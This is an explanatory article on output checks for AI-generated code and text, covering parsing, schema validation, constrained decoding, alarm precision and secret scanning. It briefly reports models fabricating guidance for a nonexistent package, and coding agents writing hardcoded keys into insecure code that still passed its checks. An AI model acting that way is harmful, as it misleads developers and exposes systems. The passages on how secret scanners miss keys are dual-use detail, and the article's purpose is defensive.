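# Output checks for AI-generated code and text: syntax, schemas, secrets, personal data and invented references

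## What an output check is and how to judge one

An output check is a test that software applies to text or code produced by a language model before anyone runs, stores or reads it. Many developers call it an output guardrail. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how writing tends to continue. Companies now put its output directly into configuration files, databases and code repositories, often without anyone reading it first. A missing bracket can stop a program from starting, and anyone can copy a password that ends up in a public repository.

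Developers use such checks to catch many kinds of output, including swearing and praise for competitors. The faults in code and factual text fall into three groups. Malformed output breaks the rules of its format. Leaking output reveals a secret (a credential such as a password or API key) or somebody's personal data. Fabricated output refers to a file, function, package or web page that does not exist, or makes a statement that its sources do not support. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) compares a syntax error to bad grammar because it breaks the language's internal rules, whereas a call to a function that its library lacks contradicts facts about the world. A parser can detect a syntax error from the output alone, but detecting a call to a missing function requires checking the library.

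Models fabricate partly because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from probabilities learned in training. Writing a package's name this way doesn't involve checking the index that lists packages. An agent with search tools can look a name up, but only when it calls the tool. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn against blaming word-by-word writing alone, since people also speak one word at a time, and offer a statistical explanation. The first stage of training fits a model to the distribution of a body of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which to work out the missing ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur there exactly once, a model straight out of this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Most benchmarks then give a point for a lucky guess and nothing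 for "I don't know". Function names in a private repository are probably harder still, because the model may never have seen them unless somebody puts the code in the prompt.

A model can invent detailed guidance for a package that does not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of code hallucination, tested models by requesting help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, which is not on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. The prompt fooled 16 of the 17 models in the study.

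### How it differs from filtering, training and testing

An input filter checks the request instead of the reply. *Guardrail Types*, from the documentation of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, describes "input rails", which screen requests before the call to the model, and "output rails", which filter, edit or block the reply after it. Filtering the input is little help against a fabricated import, because the request that led to it may have been ordinary.

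Training and prompting change how often a fault occurs, but they don't show whether a particular output contains it. In the talk *Trust, but Verify*, Rajpal (2023), co-founder of Guardrails AI, pointed out that a prompt can state a requirement and a search can supply the right documents, but neither step tests whether the reply follows them. Rajpal also described prompts that stopped working after the provider changed the underlying model. Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid next tokens while the model writes, gives a guarantee, but mainly about the output's form.

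Testing comes later, once the code can run, and by then the developer has usually installed the packages the model named, which is too late if one of them is malicious. A test also finds a missing function only if it executes the line that needs it. An output check doesn't run the code, so it can be done earlier, but it can't answer some questions. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) distinguish a guard, which inspects an output before use, from a monitor, which watches a program run and can stop it. They prove that, for a model able to produce any finite string, a guard can stop all forbidden text without stopping harmless text if and only if some algorithm can decide what the rule forbids. A ban on listed phrasings meets this condition, but a ban on programs that will at some point take a harmful action does not. A monitor can enforce the second ban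 exactly if it observes every action and can stop it.

Parsing a file and looking up a name in a fixed list are both decidable, which is a large part of their appeal. The theorem does not cover a model whose outputs have a maximum length. It also does not give the error rate of a real check in ordinary use, which has to be measured.

### The parts of a check

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to add invoice e-mails to a small billing application, and gets this back:

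```
settings.json
{
  "sender": "billing@example.com",
  "retry_limit": "three",
}

requirements.txt
example-invoice-mailer

billing/send_invoice.py
import example_invoice_mailer
from billing.customers import get_invoice_email

API_KEY = "EXAMPLE-KEY-NOT-REAL"

def send_invoice(customer_id, pdf):
    # e.g. Jane Placeholder, jane.placeholder@example.com
    # Attachments may be up to 10 MB, see
    # docs.example.com/invoice-mailer/attachments
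    to = get_invoice_email(customer_id)
    example_invoice_mailer.send(to, pdf, key=API_KEY)
```

The key, names and addresses are placeholders. In the example, the key is live and Jane is a real customer whose details the assistant got from a database. The project does have a file `billing/customers.py`, but its function that returns an address is called `find_billing_contact`.

Every check on this reply extracts a target from the output and compares it with a source of truth. The verdict (pass, fail or unknown) leads to an action: block the output, repair it, redact part of it, ask the model again, or warn a person. For the second import, the target is the name `get_invoice_email` together with the module that should contain it, and the source of truth is the repository. The module exists but the function does not, so the verdict is fail, and a sensible action is to return the reply to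 the model with a note that the function is missing.

| Fault | What the check asks | Source of truth | In the invoice reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | Does it parse? | Grammar of JSON or Python | The comma after `"three"` |
| Malformed | Does the data fit the expected structure? | The application's schema | `retry_limit` holds a word where the application wants a number |
| Leaking | Does it contain a secret? | Known credential formats | The value of `API_KEY` |
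| Leaking | Does it contain personal data? | Types of data to protect, and who may see them | Jane's name and address |
| Fabricated | Do the project's files, functions and settings exist? | The repository | `get_invoice_email` |
| Fabricated | Does the library offer this call? | The library's installed version | `send(to, pdf, key=...)` |
| Fabricated | Does the package exist? | A public registry | `example-invoice-mailer` |
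| Fabricated | Does the page or cited work exist? | The web, or an index of publications | The documentation link |
| Fabricated | Do the sources support the statement? | The documents themselves | "up to 10 MB" |

The sources of truth that checks rely on vary widely in quality. A grammar defines exactly which files parse. There is no comparable list of everything that is private, and a program that looks for e-mail addresses will flag `billing@example.com`, the address the company sends its own mail from, just as it flags a private individual's.

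The verdict "unknown" is easy to leave out. It matters most for the fabricated group, where the check often has to query the source of truth over a network. If the registry doesn't respond, the check has no evidence about the package and should record "unknown" rather than a pass or a fail.

### Validation frameworks

A validation framework is a library of ready-made checks and the code that runs them around a call to a model. Guardrails AI's *Validators* defines the validator, the framework's basic unit, as a method that encodes some criteria and tests whether a value meets them. The developer can supply the sources to check against at run time, such as the paths of the articles that a summary should match. PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, lists a validator that tests whether text parses as JSON, and the Guardrails AI catalogue has another that sends a request to a web address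 to check whether it responds.

The action taken when a check fails is set separately from the check itself. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* shows what each option does with one bad output, "damn you!". "Reask" returns it to the model with an explanation of what was wrong. "Fix" deletes the offending word and leaves "you!", "refrain" returns nothing, and "exception" raises an error for the surrounding program to handle. "Noop", the default, logs the failure and lets the text through unchanged, which can surprise users. In an example from Guardrails AI, a check for personal data fails on a sentence with a name and an e-mail address, and the sentence still comes out unchanged. By contrast, a violation in OpenAI's own Guardrails library stops execution unless the developer suppresses the error, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*. A system can also vary the action with the fault. The output guard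 in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) blocks prohibited content but revises a reply that leaks private data and then releases it.

Frameworks tend to handle "unknown" results badly. Guardrails AI's *Validator* class reference allows only "pass" and "fail" as outcomes. OpenAI's *Quickstart* explains that, by default, its library treats a check that cannot run as one that raised no alarm, and only a strict setting turns the failure into an error. The documentation calls this default "fail-safe", but it would let every package through if a package check crashed during a registry outage.

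Where the check runs also matters. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models behind a proxy that uses Guardrails AI. In its synchronous mode, the proxy waits for the complete reply, then runs all its validators before the user sees any of it. Output can more easily escape checks in systems where several agents hand work to one another. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* states that output guardrails in its agent toolkit run only for the agent that produces the final output. If an earlier agent writes `send_invoice.py` to disk, no output guardrail examines the file, so the developer needs a check on the file-writing tool itself.

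### Precision, recall and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well a check works. Recall is the share of real faults it catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, 40 of them faulty. A check with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 36 of the faulty outputs and wrongly flag 48 of the 960 sound ones.

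| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Sound outputs | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Precision is 36 out of 84, or 43%. More than half of the alarms are wrong, even though 90% and 5% both sound respectable. The check still does useful work, since only 4 of the 916 outputs that pass are faulty, about 0.4%, against 4% before. If *p* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

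precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When faults are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, so the false-alarm rate affects precision more than recall does. In this example, perfect recall would raise precision only to 45%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 60%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. In Axelsson's example, a small site logs a million audit records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even if a detector misses nothing, only two-thirds of its alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that the security officer would have learned to ignore all alarms long before the share fell that low. Faults in generated code are presumably much more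 common than break-ins, though a leaked live key may be rare enough for the comparison to hold. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for a particular local language setting, reports from deployment that false alarms can substantially degrade the user's experience and raise maintenance costs.

Because precision depends on *p*, a check's precision in one setting does not carry over to a setting where *p* is different. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested a rule that flags sudden jumps in the price of stock-index futures as economic announcements, and compared its alarms with the official calendar. On the Federal Reserve's scheduled meeting days, when every candidate was a real announcement, the rule's precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had an announcement, it was 91%. On a run of business days in the middle of the month,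 when only about 10% of the candidates were real, it was 18.3%. The formula above predicted 17.7% for those mid-month days, while averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%.

Readers can easily make the same mistake with published figures for output checks. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* scores a check on examples that people have labelled in advance, which is reasonable. But if half of the examples in such a set are faulty, the check with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate will have a precision of 95% on that set and only 43% on the assistant's real output, where faults are rarer.

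Any figure should be reported with its unit and, for checks that produce a score, the threshold used. A check's recall and false-alarm rate both change with the threshold. OpenAI's *hallucination detection* guide suggests starting at 0.7, then going up towards 0.9 to avoid borderline flags or down to 0.6 to catch subtler errors. The unit matters because a 5% false-alarm rate per output is tolerable for some purposes, but 5% per reference (any name that points to something outside the output) is far worse. If the errors are independent, a sound output with ten references would then have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

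Recall is the hardest of the three to estimate in practice, because somebody has to find the 4 faults among the 916 outputs that raised no alarm. Estimating precision only requires going through the 84 alarms.

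## Checking that output parses and matches a schema

A parser is a program that reads text according to a grammar and works out its structure. Parsing fails if the text breaks the grammar, so a parser can serve as an output check. Few output checks use fewer resources, since a parser needs no network and can check a typical source file in a fraction of a second. The main difficulty is deciding which text to give it and which grammar to use.

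### From reply to error message

A chat reply usually mixes code with explanation, so the check has to separate them. Models usually put code between lines of three backticks, so a short program can extract it. Extraction fails when the model leaves out the closing line or writes a documentation file that itself contains code blocks. Coding agents largely avoid the problem because they pass a file's contents to a file-writing tool without surrounding prose.

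The check then applies the edit to a copy of the file and parses the whole file, because models often return only the lines they changed, and a line can be valid alone but wrong in its place. Suppose a later edit to `send_invoice.py` rewrites the line `to = get_invoice_email(customer_id)` without its four leading spaces. The line is still valid Python by itself, but it leaves the function above it without a body, so Python reports at line 10 that it expected an indented block after the function definition on line 6.

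The last step is to report the line and the message to whoever will repair the file. The line is where the parser stopped, which may not be where the mistake is. For the stray comma in `settings.json`, older versions of Python report a missing property name on line 4, where the closing brace is. Python 3.13 and later report an illegal trailing comma on line 3, which is much easier to act on.

### Syntax trees, strict parsers and tolerant ones

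When parsing succeeds, the result is a syntax tree, the structured form of the program. For the line above, the tree looks roughly like this:

```
Assignment
  target: name "to"
  value:  call
            function: name "get_invoice_email"
            argument: name "customer_id"
```

Checks on names start from this tree because it separates a real call from the same word in a comment or quoted text, which a plain text search can't do reliably. The tree doesn't show whether `get_invoice_email` exists, so the original `send_invoice.py` parses without errors.

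Python's own parser returns an error message and no tree when it finds a syntax error. Tree-sitter, a parsing library popular in code editors, returns a tree even for broken code, because an editor has to colour a file correctly while somebody is halfway through typing a line. Where the text doesn't fit the grammar, Tree-sitter marks the bad region with an error node, or adds a node labelled "missing" where, say, a bracket should be.

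For a pass-or-fail verdict, a strict parser is the better choice, ideally the one used by the compiler or interpreter that will later process the code. Tree-sitter grammars often accept some programs that a compiler rejects. A tolerant parser like tree-sitter is useful when a check needs the names in a broken or incomplete file. However, tree-sitter returns a tree for almost any input, so a check that only tests for a tree will pass almost everything. The check has to search the tree for error nodes.

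Strict parsers also miss some errors. Python's `ast.parse`, the usual tool for this check, accepts a `return` statement outside a function, but the compiler rejects it.

### Fragments, templates and mixed files

A parser raises false alarms when the text isn't meant to be a complete file in the language it expects. For example, a model explaining a change may show one method without its class, or write `...` in place of unchanged code. A bare `...` is a syntax error in JavaScript but a valid expression in Python, so if a Python fragment overwrites the real file, the result can still parse even though working code is missing. A comment such as "rest of the file unchanged" can cause the same problem in any language that allows comments.

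A template, such as a configuration file containing `{{ customer.name }}`, may become valid only after another program fills in the value. The check can fill the template with sample values and parse the result, or use a parser made for the template language. Some files combine several languages, such as a web component with HTML, styling and JavaScript. A Python parser treats a database query inside a program as quoted text, so it doesn't catch a misspelling such as `SELCT`.

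The language version also matters. Python 3.10 introduced the `match` statement, so a check that runs on Python 3.9 will reject correct code that uses it. TypeScript's configuration file, `tsconfig.json`, may contain comments and trailing commas, so the comma that breaks `settings.json` is harmless there, and a strict JSON parser would wrongly flag it. A check that has no parser for the language or version should return "unknown".

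### Syntax checks inside coding agents

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential example, a coding agent with a linter built into its editor. A linter is a program that checks source code for likely mistakes. The agent edited a file by specifying a range of lines and the text to replace them. If the linter found a serious error, such as broken syntax, the system discarded the edit, showed the agent the error message and the code before and after the edit, and asked it to try again.

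Yang and colleagues tested the agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. It solved 18.0% of them with the linter and 15.0% without. The difference is nine tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the agent clearly made many mistakes for a linter to catch, since 51.7% of its runs on the full benchmark had at least one failed edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, which fell to 57.2% after one failure, presumably in part because difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time.

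The linter worked only on Python, so *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) added ESLint, a JavaScript linter, to get a similar check when it moved the agent to JavaScript projects.

Current agents tend to add a language server, the background program that supplies a code editor's error markings. Nous Research's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)*, part of the documentation for its agent Hermes, describes a two-step check. After Hermes writes a file, it parses it, which takes microseconds. If the syntax is clean, it uses a language server to check for deeper problems such as wrong types and undefined names. Hermes compares the results with the errors present before the edit and reports only the new ones, by line and column. This keeps the agent from trying to fix errors that were already in the project.

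SWE-agent undoes a bad edit, whereas Hermes leaves the faulty file on disk and gives the agent the error list. This lets the agent make a change that takes two edits, though the project may be broken between them. If the language server is missing or crashes, Hermes silently falls back to the syntax result, so a clean report can mean that no type check ran.

Language servers also carry a risk that plain parsers don't, because some run code from the project they examine. Rust's, for instance, runs the project's build scripts. Nous Research therefore lets only a few servers start in a repository that the agent has just downloaded.

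The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes plugins that use a language server to analyse every file after an edit. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, takes a similar approach, which its blog presents as a faster alternative to building the whole project after each change and waiting for the build to fail.

### Validating data against a schema

A file can parse and still be useless to the program that reads it. Without its stray comma, `settings.json` is valid JSON, but the application cannot retry "three" times if it needs a number. A schema is a description of the structure that data must have, and JSON Schema is the most common language for writing one. A schema for the invoice settings might be:

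```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "sender": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[^@\\s]+@example\\.com$"
    },
    "retry_limit": {
      "type": "integer",
      "minimum": 0,
      "maximum": 10
    },
    "log_level": {
      "enum": ["info", "warning", "error"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["sender", "retry_limit"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each keyword is a small test. `type` sets the kind of value, `enum` lists the only values allowed, and `pattern` gives a regular expression (a formula for matching text) that a string must match. The pattern here accepts any address at `example.com`. A validator goes through the repaired file as follows:

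| Keyword | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `type` (whole file) | Is it an object, meaning a set of named values? | Pass |
| `required` | Are `sender` and `retry_limit` present? | Pass |
| `additionalProperties` | Is every name one of the three in the schema? | Pass |
| `type` and `pattern` (`sender`) | Is it text, and does it match? | Pass |
| `type` (`retry_limit`) | Is it a whole number? | Fail |
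| `minimum` and `maximum` (`retry_limit`) | Is the number from 0 to 10? | Not applicable, since the value is text |
| `enum` (`log_level`) | Is it one of the three words? | Not applicable, since the optional setting is absent |

The common Python validator gives the message `'three' is not of type 'integer'` and the location, `retry_limit`. The check can send both back to the model, which replaces `"three"` with `3`, and the validator then runs again on the whole file. Some libraries repair simple cases by turning the text `"3"` into the number 3. They can't do this with the word "three", and silently substituting a default could leave a wrong value that passes validation.

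Two defaults in JSON Schema surprise people. A property is optional unless `required` lists it, and unknown properties are allowed unless the schema forbids them. Without the last two keywords of the schema above, a file with a misspelled `"retry_limits": "three"` would pass, because the correctly spelled setting would be optional and the validator would accept the misspelled one without checking its value.

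JSON Schema can't express some rules. It has no standard keyword for comparing two values in the same file, so it can't require an end date to fall after a start date, or an invoice total to equal the sum of its lines. It also can't require that a customer number exist in the company's database. Developers write such rules as ordinary code that runs after the schema check. The database check depends on an outside source, so its result can also be "unknown".

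### Constrained decoding

All of this happens after the model has finished writing. The alternative, constrained decoding, works while the model is still writing. According to a case study on the JSON Schema project's website about a company that sells constrained decoding, generating again after each failure is slow, multiplies costs and may never succeed.

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The constraint software works out which tokens could legally come next, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one. If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens, then

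new probability of *t* = *p*(*t*) / *Z* if *t* is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the model has just written `"retry_limit": ` and only four tokens have any real chance of coming next. The probabilities here are made up:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (start of a text value) | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `3` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `5` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
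| `null` (no value) | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.40, so the probability of `3` rises from 0.30 to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Without the mask, the model would have started a text value half the time. After `3`, the mask blocks a second digit, because that would make the number at least 30, which exceeds the maximum. After a comma, it blocks the closing brace, which prevents the stray comma. It lets the model stop only once the object is complete.

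So if generation finishes normally and the software implements the schema correctly, the output will match the schema. Developers can use the same method to restrict function names to those in a library's documentation, or package names to those in a registry.

The guarantee fails if generation stops early. A reply that hits its length limit is cut off, and an incomplete object does not parse even though every token in it was allowed. A provider may also return a refusal instead of the data. A different problem arises when the schema doesn't allow a refusal or "not known". For example, the mask in the table removes `null`, so the model must write a number even when it has no basis for one.

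Masking can also distort the choice between valid outputs, because it checks only whether the next token can lead to a valid output, not how likely it is to. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) call it myopic in *The Format Tax*. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Only 10% of its outputs that start with A are valid, but all those that start with B are. Then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or 13%, of its valid outputs start with A. With token masking, the model still starts with A 60% of the time, and is then forced to continue in a way it would rarely have chosen.

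*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case where masking changes a value. A model is about to write 89,000, the mask blocks the comma, and the model goes on to write 890000.

### How well the software supports real schemas

Geng and colleagues also measured how often constrained decoding actually produces output that matches the schema. They collected 9,558 schemas from real use, including function definitions, configuration files and schemas from public GitHub repositories. They tested four open-source tools (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the services of OpenAI and Google. The open-source tools all ran with the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B. For each schema, they recorded whether the tool accepted it and whether the output passed a separate validator. A tool failed on a schema if it took more than 40 seconds to prepare the schema or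 more than 40 seconds to generate the output.

On simple function definitions, all six did well, with valid output for 86% to 96% of schemas. The model without any constraint managed 90%. The differences were much larger on GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields:

| Tool | Accepted the schema | Valid output, of all schemas | Valid output, of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 13% | 13% |
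| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's service used its own model, so its figures are not directly comparable with the rest. Still, the service rejected 91% of the schemas and handled the others correctly, which suggests a cautious design. Outlines failed mainly because it ran out of time. The tests date from around the start of 2025, so the tools have probably improved since then.

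Rejecting a schema is a visible failure, but a tool can also accept a schema and not enforce part of it. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 groups of features. XGrammar failed to process at least one schema in only three groups, but in 38 it allowed some data that the schema forbids. Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 groups and allowed forbidden data in one.

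Newer models still have this problem. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on extracting data from 115 meeting transcripts, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider enforcing it as well. Enforcement raised the share of replies that passed validation from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Truncation may have caused the drop, since the benchmark limited replies to 2,048 tokens. Running an ordinary validator on the finished output takes almost no compute, and is still worthwhile when the provider promises that the output will match the schema.

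### Whether a forced format harms reasoning

Constrained decoding prevents formatting errors, but some researchers suspect that it makes models reason worse. The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on several reasoning tasks. One task was to join the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "nrdn". The models answered in ordinary prose, in a format described in the prompt, or in the provider's "JSON mode", which is supposed to ensure valid JSON.

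Performance on reasoning tasks generally got worse as the format became stricter, while performance on classification tasks often improved. One cause was the order of the fields. On the letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the model had to answer before it had worked anything out. A validator would not have caught this, because JSON Schema does not constrain the order of properties.

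Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. One of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to "use the tool" but didn't mention JSON or name the fields. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and the constrained version scored slightly higher on all three: 78% against 77% on school mathematics, 77% against 73% on the letter task, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. Castillo (2024) accepted in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* that the original study had major flaws, but still concluded that the effect can be real.

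Asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it by blocking tokens that would break it can have separate effects. Kurt isolated the effect of enforcement by using the same prompt with and without it, but tested only one model. Lee and colleagues measured both effects across ten models, four formats, and tasks in mathematics, science, logic and writing. On average across the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

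The scores of three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, barely fell when the prompt asked for a format, and sometimes rose. But when the provider enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training on structured output had covered only JSON.

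The newest test gave results more favourable to enforcement. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compared masked and unmasked output from open models, with the prompt and format held fixed, and found that masking consistently matched or beat free generation. They also prove that, given the reasoning the model has already written, masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer if that answer fits the schema. This is because masking divides the answer's probability by the *Z* of each step, and no *Z* is greater than 1. In the retry example, if 3 is the right number, masking raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.75. If the right answer is `null`, which doesn't fit the schema, masking cuts its probability from 0.10 to zero.

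This is compatible with the distortion described earlier, because although no valid answer becomes less likely, a wrong one may gain more probability than the right one. The proof also doesn't cover reasoning that the model writes inside the constrained format. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect there could be positive or negative.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found a small loss from enforcement. The models and tasks differ, but I think the scoring matters at least as much in explaining their result.

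When a reply did not parse, one group of researchers searched its text for the answer anyway, so unconstrained generation was penalized little for malformed output. Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if software could not extract it. The lenient rule is better for measuring reasoning, while the strict one is closer to how an application works, since a program has to read the reply.

Their biggest gains, of up to 17.4%, came from limits on the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters for the letter task. Enforcing the format alone helped less. Very small models may be a special case. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models with fewer than three billion parameters, following a rigid schema can use up a significant part of the model's capacity.

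The most dependable remedy is to let the model reason first and format afterwards. Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in 2. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted reply helped in 43 combinations but hurt in 11. A method from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) needs only one call: the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches on the format constraint. In the group's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

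### Valid output with false contents

None of these methods checks whether the values are true. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each field of the reply with a reference answer. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its replies were correct in every field, in scores that give complex schemas more weight. The best model on individual fields, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of them right. On meeting transcripts, the best score was 23.7%.

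Errors that pass a schema check look ordinary. In one transcript, a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35". The field was present and its type was correct, so no schema could have caught the error.

The true error rate is probably lower than these scores imply. The benchmark requires an exact match, so "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and a correct list in a different order also loses points. Some reference answers may also be wrong. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) found major errors in the reference answers of every existing structured-output dataset it examined. But strict scoring alone can't explain an answer like "25 to 35". Singh and colleagues also work for a company whose own model was among the 21.

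The invoice settings have the same weakness. Suppose the company sends its invoices from `billing@example.com` and its mail provider allows three retries. A file that gives the sender as `refunds@example.com` and the retry limit as 9 would parse and pass every test in the schema, including the pattern and the range, even though both values are wrong.

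## Finding secrets in generated code and text

The line that sets `API_KEY` in `send_invoice.py` is valid Python, so it passes a syntax check. But the string is a secret because it grants access to a system, a service or data. Anyone who reads the key can send mail from the invoice company's account until somebody cancels the key. Jane's address doesn't grant access to anything, so it needs a check for personal data instead.

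Only the provider that issued a key can confirm whether it works, so most detectors rely on indirect signs, such as the key's format or the name of the variable that holds it.

### Copied, memorised and invented strings

A string that looks like a secret can get into a model's output in three ways. The model may copy it from the prompt or from a file an agent has read, reproduce it from training data, or make it up as a placeholder for the user to replace. Copied and memorised secrets are leaks, but a placeholder such as `YOUR_API_KEY` doesn't give access to anything.

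In chats, most real secrets seem to come from the users. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used text patterns to search for secrets in ChatGPT conversations containing code, from April 2023 to May 2024. The patterns matched in 1,380 conversations, but many of the matches were placeholders that the model had written. A classifier trained to recognise placeholders cut the number to 209, and manual inspection found real secrets in 111 of those. The user had supplied the secret in 84 of the 111, but these 84 contained only 34 different keys because some users had sent the same prompt several times. The other 27 might include copied keys that the comparison with the user's text missed, keys the model had memorised, or very convincing inventions.

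Memorised secrets are harder to count, but commercial models do contain them. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (*Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, 2026) recovered credentials from three deployed systems using only the text those systems returned.

An invented value can also become a secret once the code is deployed. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed 170 cases in which a coding agent's work passed its checks but was insecure. In ten of them, the agent had written a signing key, token or password directly into the code. An application uses a signing key to prove that it issued a login token. If a company deploys the code with the made-up key in it, anyone who can read the code can forge a login. A check should therefore flag invented values too, even though nothing has leaked yet.

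### Provider patterns and checksums

Many providers give their keys a recognisable format that a regular expression can find. A classic GitHub access token, for example, starts with `ghp_`, followed by 30 random characters and a 6-character checksum, according to the source code of *keyhog-scanner 0.5.39*. In *Behind GitHub's new authentication token formats*, GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce the false-alarm rate of its scanning to 0.5%.

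The checksum in a GitHub token removes most of the remaining false alarms. A scanner calculates it from the 30 random characters and compares the result with the last six, without using a network. Six random characters would match about once in 57 billion tries, so a token that a model makes up with the right prefix and length will almost certainly fail. A copied or memorised token will pass, and so will one that GitHub has already revoked, because the checksum doesn't depend on whether the token is still active.

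Pattern rules find only the formats they were written for, and small changes to a secret can defeat them. For example, a GitHub token that starts with `ghp_` loses that prefix when it is encoded in Base64, a common way of representing data as text. A rule that looks for the prefix will miss the encoded token, but anyone who decodes it can still use it to gain access. In February 2025, GitHub (2025) extended its scanner to detect four types of its own tokens in Base64.

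A rule can also fail because of the characters next to the key. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys that fit a scanner's own rules and placed them in surroundings such as a settings file, a list and a web address. The first scanner tested was Mishra's own. In ten types of surroundings, the correct rule caught more than 99% of keys. When a key ended in a hyphen, it caught only 52%, and about a quarter of the keys set off no alarm. The faulty rules required a word boundary after the key, and regular expressions don't recognise one between a hyphen and a quotation mark. If the last character is random, the scanner silently misses one in 64 keys for the e-mail service SendGrid.

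Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, had a different fault in the version that Mishra tested. For six of the nine types of key it covered, it found the key only if one of a few characters came next, such as a quotation mark or a space. It missed the key if a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand came next. Ampersands separate the values in a web address, so Gitleaks would miss one of these keys in the middle of a link.

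### Entropy

Some secrets have no fixed format. Scanners look for these with entropy, a measure of how varied the characters in a string are. If *p* is the share of the string that a given character makes up, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the different characters. In "password", six letters occur once each, and each adds 1/8 × 3 = 0.375. The letter "s" occurs twice and adds 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. The total is 2.75 bits. A string that uses each of the 16 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) exactly once has 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits, the most that hexadecimal text can have.

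The scanner flags strings whose Shannon entropy per character exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that random keys score higher than ordinary words. But the formula ignores the order of the characters, so `0123456789abcdef` gets the full 4 bits even though it is easy to guess. Length also limits the score, so an eight-character password can't score above 3 bits even if it is random.

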